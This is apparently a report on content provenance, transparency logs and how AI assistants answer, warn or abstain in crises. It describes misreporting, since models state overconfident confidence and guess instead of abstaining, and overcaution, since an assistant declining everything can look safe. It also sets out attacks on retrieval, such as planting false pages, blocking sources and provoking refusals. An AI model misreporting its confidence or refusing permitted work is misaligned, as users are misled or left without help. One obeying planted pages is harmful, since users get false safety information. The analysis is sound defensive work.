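The main standard for recording the origin and edits of photographs, video and sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file. The record can state what device made the file, when, and what changes followed. It also contains a hash of the content, so a program can detect any later change. Each editing program can add its own record, which lets the reader trace the file's history back to the camera.

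An AI system could use a camera's digital signature to check whether a picture of a collapsed bridge came from a news agency's camera that morning. But a genuine picture may show a different bridge from the one named in the caption, and signing devices can have flaws. In September 2025, Nikon withdrew the certificates for its signing system after a user showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture it had not taken.

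Most pictures have no such record, and many social networks remove the record from files that people upload. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery. The standard does not require a public log, so if thieves stole a newspaper's signing key, the newspaper might have no way to find out what they had signed with it.

### Who signs, and what the log stores

No major news agency or encyclopaedia appears to run a public log of everything it publishes. The closest work on web pages is a Mozilla proposal to give web applications, such as encrypted messaging services, stronger guarantees of integrity and transparency (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2*, 2026). The proposal covers the code that a site sends to the browser, not the accuracy or history of articles.

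For news, an entry could contain the publisher's name, the article's permanent address, the time, a hash of the text and a reference to the previous version, all signed by the publisher. A large agency could easily sign its entries, but a town council would need website software that signed them automatically. With automatic signing, an intruder who had an editor's password would also get valid signatures. A separate key held by a second person would be safer for important announcements but slower in an emergency.

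A log can also work without publishers' signatures. Go's log records what its servers received from each source, so authors don't have to manage keys. A web archive could likewise log a hash of every page it saves, at the time it saves it. If archive.today had done this with independent witnesses, anyone could have shown that the altered pages no longer matched their original hashes. An archive could still log a copy that was false from the start, so it would be better for several archives to record the same page.

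The log should store hashes instead of full texts, because a publisher may need to delete a libellous article or a private address, and nobody can remove a log entry without breaking the later proofs. Valsorda uses hashes for a similar reason, to stop people from putting unwanted material permanently into a log. Very short texts need a random value mixed in before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash "open" and "closed" and see which one matched.

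A hash covers an exact text, so a changed advertisement or menu on the page would break the match. Publishers would therefore have to agree on what counts as the article. AI systems also usually work with passages, which they cannot check against a hash of the whole article. A publisher could solve this by making a Merkle tree of the paragraphs. Checking one paragraph out of 64 would then take only six extra hashes.

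Encyclopaedias and official datasets are easier to log than news because Wikipedia's edit histories and statistics offices' numbered releases already separate one version from the next. Estonia has used a related hash-based system for more than a decade to detect changes to records in some state registers.

### Corrections and the newest version

A log never replaces an old entry, so a publisher would correct an article by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. An AI system could then see that the article had changed, and when. A withdrawal would work the same way.

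An intruder can add a new version too, and the log doesn't show whether a version is a forgery or an honest correction. But it can make some forgeries easier to spot. Newspapers rarely rewrite articles from years ago, so a new version of one should trigger an automatic alert to the editors. Publishers could also require a second editor to sign changes to anything more than a day old. Either measure would have made it harder to plant text in old articles, as the Ghostwriter intruders seem to have done.

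Valsorda points out that a proof shows that an entry is in the log but not that it is the latest one on its subject. This limitation matters more for breaking news. For example, someone who wanted to hide a bridge's collapse could show an assistant yesterday's entry, which lists the bridge as open, with a valid proof.

Engineers are working on indexes that would let a reader search a log and verify that the result is complete. Valsorda expected one design to be ready for use by the end of 2026. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) includes a search method for a related kind of log, which stores the keys of people who use encrypted messaging. More simply, the ministry could log its complete list of bridges every hour, even when nothing had changed. That would add only 8,760 entries a year, and an assistant could reject any list more than an hour or two old.

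A log of news would also have to last much longer than a certificate log. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, planned to shut down its older logs in February 2026 and keep only those with a newer design (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). This does little harm, because certificates soon expire. But someone may want to check a newspaper article 30 years after it was published, so libraries would need to preserve the log along with the articles.

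### Who would watch the log

Website owners watch certificate logs because a false certificate threatens them directly. A newspaper has a similar reason to watch a log of articles published in its name. Software could compare the log with the newspaper's internal list of approved articles and warn the editors about any difference. This would catch an intruder who got into the website but not one who could also change the internal list.

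Cloudflare's experience suggests the alerts would have to be rare. A news agency publishes hundreds of items a day and corrects many of them. If its monitor sent an alert for every change, the staff would soon ignore the alerts.

Wikipedia's volunteers already watch recent changes, so a public log would add little to their everyday work. It would mainly protect against someone who controls Wikimedia's servers and tries to rewrite the stored history, which is much less common than a plausible false edit.

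### Making AI systems check

Certificate Transparency became effective because a few browser makers could reject unlogged certificates, which forced websites to comply. The few companies that run large search indexes might have similar power over publishers. However, a website can replace a rejected certificate in minutes, often for free, but if AI systems ignored every unlogged news page, they would lose almost all the world's journalism, and small publishers' pages would probably be the last to return.

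If AI companies instead counted a valid proof in a page's favour but ignored a missing one, an attacker could leave the proof out. Go avoids this weakness by stopping the download. As a workable compromise, a publisher could declare in the log that it logs everything it publishes, and an assistant would treat a missing proof as a warning only for that publisher. Attackers could still imitate publishers that hadn't made this declaration.

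Ordinary software should run the check before the text reaches the model, because the model cannot distinguish a program's message that "this page has been verified" from the same words written by the page's author.

The existing certificate logs could be useful sooner. Any imitation newspaper site that shows a padlock needs a certificate, so its address appears in the public logs. Le Monde could have a monitor search for addresses that resemble its own, such as lemonde.ltd, which the Doppelganger campaign used. An AI company could look up when a supposed newspaper's site first obtained a certificate and be wary if the date is very recent. The date is only a hint, because honest new sites also have recent certificates and an attacker can buy an old address.

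### Checking copies from unfamiliar places

A log can make copies of a failed website easier to trust, though it cannot put the site back online. If an assistant has a mirror's copy of the ministry's list and a proof that the list is in the log, it can check the copy no matter who runs the mirror. In Valsorda's design, the proof is distributed with the data, so the reader does not have to contact the log.

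In 2025, people used volunteers' copies of datasets that the CDC had taken down. If the CDC had logged the datasets' hashes first, anyone could have checked whether the volunteers had changed the copies. If Georgia's foreign ministry had signed its posts with a known key when it used a free blog in 2008, a program could have recognised them as genuine.

A ministry has to publish its key before the crisis. If it creates one after its website has failed, readers have no reason to believe that the key is genuine, just as they would have no reason to believe that a new blog really belonged to the ministry.

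### Valid proofs of false statements

A log can prove that a ministry listed a bridge as open at 10:00, but not that the bridge was open. If the bridge had fallen overnight, after the ministry's last inspection, the proof would still be valid. The Pravda network could log every article it publishes and have a valid proof for each one. An AI system that presented these proofs to users as a sign of accuracy would make the propaganda more convincing.

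Certificate logs keep out junk by accepting only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority. A news log would need an admission rule too, and whoever set it would face the same disputes as the people who rate news sites. The fairest rule would probably be to admit anyone who controls a website and tell users that an entry shows only who published a text and when.

A log also gives attackers one more service to overload. During an outage, existing proofs would keep working, but publishers could not add new entries. Using several logs would reduce that risk, but it would not help a town whose internet connection was down. Its officials might telephone a local radio station about the collapse, and the station would post the news on its website without a log entry. An assistant that accepted only logged reports would ignore the post.

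## Deciding when to answer, warn or stay silent in a crisis

On the morning of the bridge collapse, an assistant may find that the ministry's site is down, the regional newspaper is unreachable and only the radio station's unlogged post is still online. It can state that the bridge has fallen, pass on the post with a warning, or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The company that runs the assistant largely chooses among these responses in advance, through training and instructions.

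### The basic rule

Suppose a right answer does the user an amount of good b, a wrong one does harm c, and silence does neither. If the answer has a chance p of being right, answering gains pb − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than zero only when

p > c / (b + c)

If a right answer gains 1 (b) and a wrong answer loses 4 (c), the threshold is 80%. At that level, four right answers out of five gain 4 and the wrong one loses 4, so the assistant does no better than by staying silent. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this threshold rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

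The threshold should depend on what the user will do with the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. The harms in this table are illustrative.

| Question | Good from a right answer | Harm from a wrong one | Threshold |
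| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What year did the bridge open? (for a quiz) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Has the bridge fallen? (from a worried relative abroad) | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Can we drive out over the bridge? (from a family in town X) | 1 | 19 | 95% |

The assistant also needs less certainty to answer "no" than "yes", because a false "yes" could kill the family, while a false "no" may only send them on a detour. A 50% threshold might be enough for "no". If the evidence gives a 70% chance that the bridge is standing, neither answer meets its threshold, so the assistant should say that it cannot confirm the bridge is safe and suggest another route.

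The rule also leaves out the harm that silence often does in an emergency. If that harm is s, the threshold falls to (c − s) / (b + c). For a family that has to leave rising water immediately, s might be 9, and the 95% threshold would drop to 50%. A company can reduce s by giving people another source of help, which lets it keep the threshold high.

### Models' confidence in their own answers

To use the rule, the company needs an estimate of p. The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that scoring a model by the rule gives it an incentive to abstain at the right time but does not ensure that its reported confidence matches its true chance of success.

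Some models are about as well calibrated as a person. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and averaged the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing at random, with stated confidence equal to the chance of being right, would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested.

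In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) ran a test closer to an assistant's work, in which models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers with about 98% confidence, but about 82% of those were correct. Claude Fable 5 did better. When the folder also held irrelevant files, its most confident answers averaged 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy. The test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez later found that the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers, so the true gaps may be smaller. Even so, a company that took the 98% at face value would let GPT-5.6 Sol answer the family's question, although 82% is far below 95%.

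Searching the web can make overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen2.5-3B on questions that it got wrong both with and without search. On one set of questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% from memory, 90% with search, and 95% after training to use search. On mathematics problems, a tool that ran code reduced overconfidence. The model is small and old, but the search result is plausible because a retrieved page looks like support even when it is wrong. Training that rewarded accurate confidence as well as right answers cut the calibration error of three small models by up to 68%.

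### Models that ignore the threshold

Even a well-calibrated model may not act on its confidence. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 how their answers to 4,326 factual questions would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but when the penalty was three or nine times the reward for a right answer, all four scored worse than if they had never answered. The researchers blame the usual benchmarks, which encourage guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know".

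The wording of an instruction can matter more than the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an instruction written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. A company whose assistant abstains often therefore can't assume that it abstains on the right questions.

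Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead, by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is too low. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that this improved the scores of all ten models they tested on very hard questions with high penalties. All ten still scored worse than if they had never answered, because they were too confident. Correcting a model's confidence with test questions helps only if those questions resemble the real ones. Moon corrected it on one set of trivia and applied the correction to another set, which resembled the first more than questions about a morning's shelling would. At a 75% threshold, the result was still worse than telling the model that it could abstain.

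The newest models show that much better abstention is possible. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts four, Carbon gains about 40 points per hundred questions and Fable loses 20. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a model scores better than it would by never answering exactly when its accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer exceeds the threshold, which is 80% here. That accuracy is about 93% for Carbon and 76% for Fable.

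During an outage, a company would do better to limit the model's confidence according to the evidence. If only one independent source is left, and sources of that kind are right 80% of the time, the system should not treat the answer as more than 80% certain, even if the model reports higher confidence. Asking the model twice and abstaining if the answers differ helped all four models in Kalai's study, but it would not solve this problem because both answers could rely on the same planted page.

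### The silence dilemma

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots left 31% of its test questions about the news unanswered in August 2024 but answered every question a year later, after they had adopted live search. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

The remaining answers, which presumably rejected the claim, rose from 51% to 65%. Of the 31 points that had been silence, about 14 became right answers and 17 became wrong ones. By these figures, answering instead of staying silent was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. The comparison is rough because both the models and the claims changed during the year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a wrong-answer rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January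 2026, so they have improved since, at least on its tests.

The increase varied by company. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's did not change. NewsGuard told Axios that the chatbots had become more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) found that reliable reports about such events were often scarce or arrived later than false ones.

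Going back to silence would help a different attacker, one who wants to hide the bridge's collapse. That attacker need only block the few sites that reported it, and a cautious assistant will say nothing. Planting documents that provoke a refusal could have the same effect without an outage. But if the assistant answers from whatever pages remain, it helps an attacker who has filled them with a false story. Attackers can learn which policy a company follows by asking its assistant a few questions, then choose their attack to match.

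A chatbot that stays silent also sends people elsewhere, often to a search engine. Search engines did worse than chatbots in NPR's test, so silence may leave the user worse off.

No single policy defeats both attackers, but the question determines whether a false answer or silence does more harm. For somebody about to act on the answer, as the family is, a false "open" is much worse than no answer, so the company should accept that an attacker may sometimes silence the assistant. But if somebody abroad asks whether soldiers have killed civilians in a town under blackout, silence may be what the killers want, so the assistant should report the available claims as unconfirmed, with their sources.

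### Between silence and a plain answer

A dated answer works well for facts that change slowly, such as a hospital's address. It is risky for a bridge under shelling, because a frightened reader may see "open as of 09:40" and act on the word "open" alone. The warning therefore has to come first, whereas Meta AI put its caveat about the Le Point story in the sixth paragraph.

The assistant can also name the sources it could not reach, so that an attacker can no longer cut off a site without readers noticing. The assistant should avoid guessing at the cause, since an attack, a government block and a publisher's own rules can look alike from outside. But a source missing from the search index produces no error, so the assistant can notice that gap only if somebody has listed in advance the sources it should find.

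Pointing people to official channels is sensible, but an official website may be what has failed. Even if it works, 100,000 users arriving within five minutes would send it more than 330 requests a second, about twice what the small server described earlier could handle. Local radio and emergency alerts to mobile phones don't slow down as more people receive them, so they are usually better. Officials can also be wrong or lying. An assistant can safely send people to the fire service for evacuation instructions, but it should not treat a defence ministry at war as the authority on who holds a village.

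A person can telephone the town hall, which most chatbots cannot do. But if 10,000 people an hour ask about the bridge and each conversation takes five minutes, the company would need more than 800 staff. It makes more sense for a small team to check the few facts that most users are asking about and write one answer for everybody. The team will need people who speak the local language and permission to publish "we do not know yet". Without that permission, pressure to produce an answer could lead the team to guess, as models do.

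None of these studies tested how people in danger respond to a dated answer or a list of missing sources. AI companies could first test this with volunteers in invented emergencies, measuring which route people choose after reading each version.

### Preparing before the sources fail

A company can list in advance the questions people will probably ask, the best source for each, and a substitute source with a different owner, host and network. Part of the list for town X might look like this.

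| Question | First source | Substitute | If both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the bridge open? | Ministry's hourly list | Traffic desk of a regional broadcaster | Give no route; name the radio station and alert service |
| Where is the nearest shelter? | Civil protection agency | Dated copy from this week | Give the emergency telephone number |
| Who controls the town? | News agency with a reporter there | Independent group that maps the front line | Report each side's claim under its name |

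Somebody should check the list every few months, because sites move and two sources can end up with the same hosting company. Local newsrooms could check a whole country's list better than engineers in California, and AI companies should pay them for it.

The company also needs direct lines to emergency services and news agencies that do not depend on their public websites. An agency's feed should carry withdrawals as well as stories, in case of another intrusion like the one at the Polish Press Agency. The company and the emergency services should exchange names, telephone numbers and signing keys beforehand. If somebody then rings claiming to speak for the ministry, staff can call back on the number they already have.

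An exercise can show whether any of this works. Engineers could run it on a private copy of the assistant, like the outage test suggested earlier, in a sequence such as this:

1. Block the ministry's site and see whether the assistant moves to the substitute.
2. Block everything that shares the substitute's hosting company.
3. Leave a false report, marked as part of the test, among the pages that still load.
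4. Restore the ministry's site with a day-old list, as could happen after a real outage.

Throughout the exercise, engineers should also ask questions whose sources still work, because otherwise an assistant that declines everything would look safe. They can score the answers with the rule above, setting a heavy penalty for dangerous advice. The people on duty should not know when the exercise will take place, so that it also shows how long they take to notice and whether anyone present has the authority to change what the assistant tells the public.

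### Published plans

AI companies have published much more about elections than about wars or disasters. For the 2024 European Parliament election, OpenAI had ChatGPT send people to the Parliament's site when they asked certain questions, such as where to vote. By 2026, ChatGPT itself was answering such questions in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT uses voting data that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, and live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. The answers also link to official sources.

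Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* describes a similar arrangement at Google, which shows official data from state and local governments and Democracy Works in its AI search features and in Gemini. These are good examples of prearranged access to trusted sources, but both companies rely on Democracy Works, so an error or outage there could affect ChatGPT and Gemini on the same day. OpenAI's plan does not cover what ChatGPT would do if one of its suppliers failed on election night.

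Anthropic tested whether Claude would search the web when asked about elections, using more than 600 prompts for the US midterms alone. The tests cover the weakness behind the Maduro errors, but not what Claude does when a search finds nothing. Tech Policy Press (2026) compared the three companies' plans and found that no other major platform had yet made a public statement on generative AI in that year's elections.

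In March 2024, the European Commission issued election guidelines for very large platforms and search engines. It recommended that their AI tools base election answers on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, warn users about possible errors and direct them to authoritative information. No major AI developer appears to have published a comparable plan for how its chatbot will respond if local sources are offline during a war or natural disaster. Google switches off AI summaries for some breaking news, but this is only a partial substitute.

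### Who is responsible under EU law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to covering this problem. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. The added duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, undergoing an annual independent audit, and giving regulators and approved researchers access to data (Search Engine Journal, 2026).

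The Act counts harm to elections and public security among those risks, so OpenAI could hardly ignore false answers during an attack. The Commission may also expect OpenAI to prepare for the loss of sources, but this is less certain. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect supervision to settle many of the questions the designation raises.

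The Act also gives the Commission two tools for crises. During a serious threat to public security or health, it can order very large services to assess how they contribute to the threat and to take measures of their own choosing, normally for up to three months. It can also invite companies to draw up voluntary crisis protocols, which may include displaying official information prominently and naming a contact person. A protocol for AI assistants could require the source lists and exercises described above. It would have to be in place before the crisis, because an order issued days later would be too late for people who asked on the first morning.

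| Law | Who has duties | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, now including ChatGPT | Risk assessment, audits, measures in a crisis | Assistants that the Commission has not designated |
| AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models; makers and users of high-risk systems | Work to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents; robustness for high-risk systems | Any specific duty for a general assistant to abstain or keep backup sources |
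| NIS2 Directive | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including search engines, cloud companies and central government | Backups, disaster recovery, crisis management, incident reports | Newspapers, and many town councils |

The AI Act treats software that prioritises emergency calls as high-risk, and its robustness rules for such systems mention backup plans. A general chatbot that suggests an evacuation route is not on the high-risk list, even though its user may be in the same danger as an emergency caller.

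Under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, a transport ministry must plan to keep its services running, but it doesn't have to make them readable by AI assistants. The regional newspaper has no duty to plan for continuity, because NIS2 does not list news media. The town may not have one either, because each EU country can choose whether to include local government. If the newspaper and the town's website both fail, the assistant may lose the only two reports of the collapse without anyone breaking these rules.

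EU law provides a warning channel that works without websites or chatbots. Where a country has a public warning system, mobile operators must send its alerts to phones in the affected area. The family in town X could get an alert that way if the phone masts still have power. Their relative abroad would not receive it, and no EU law requires the authorities to send the alert to the companies whose assistants the relative might ask.
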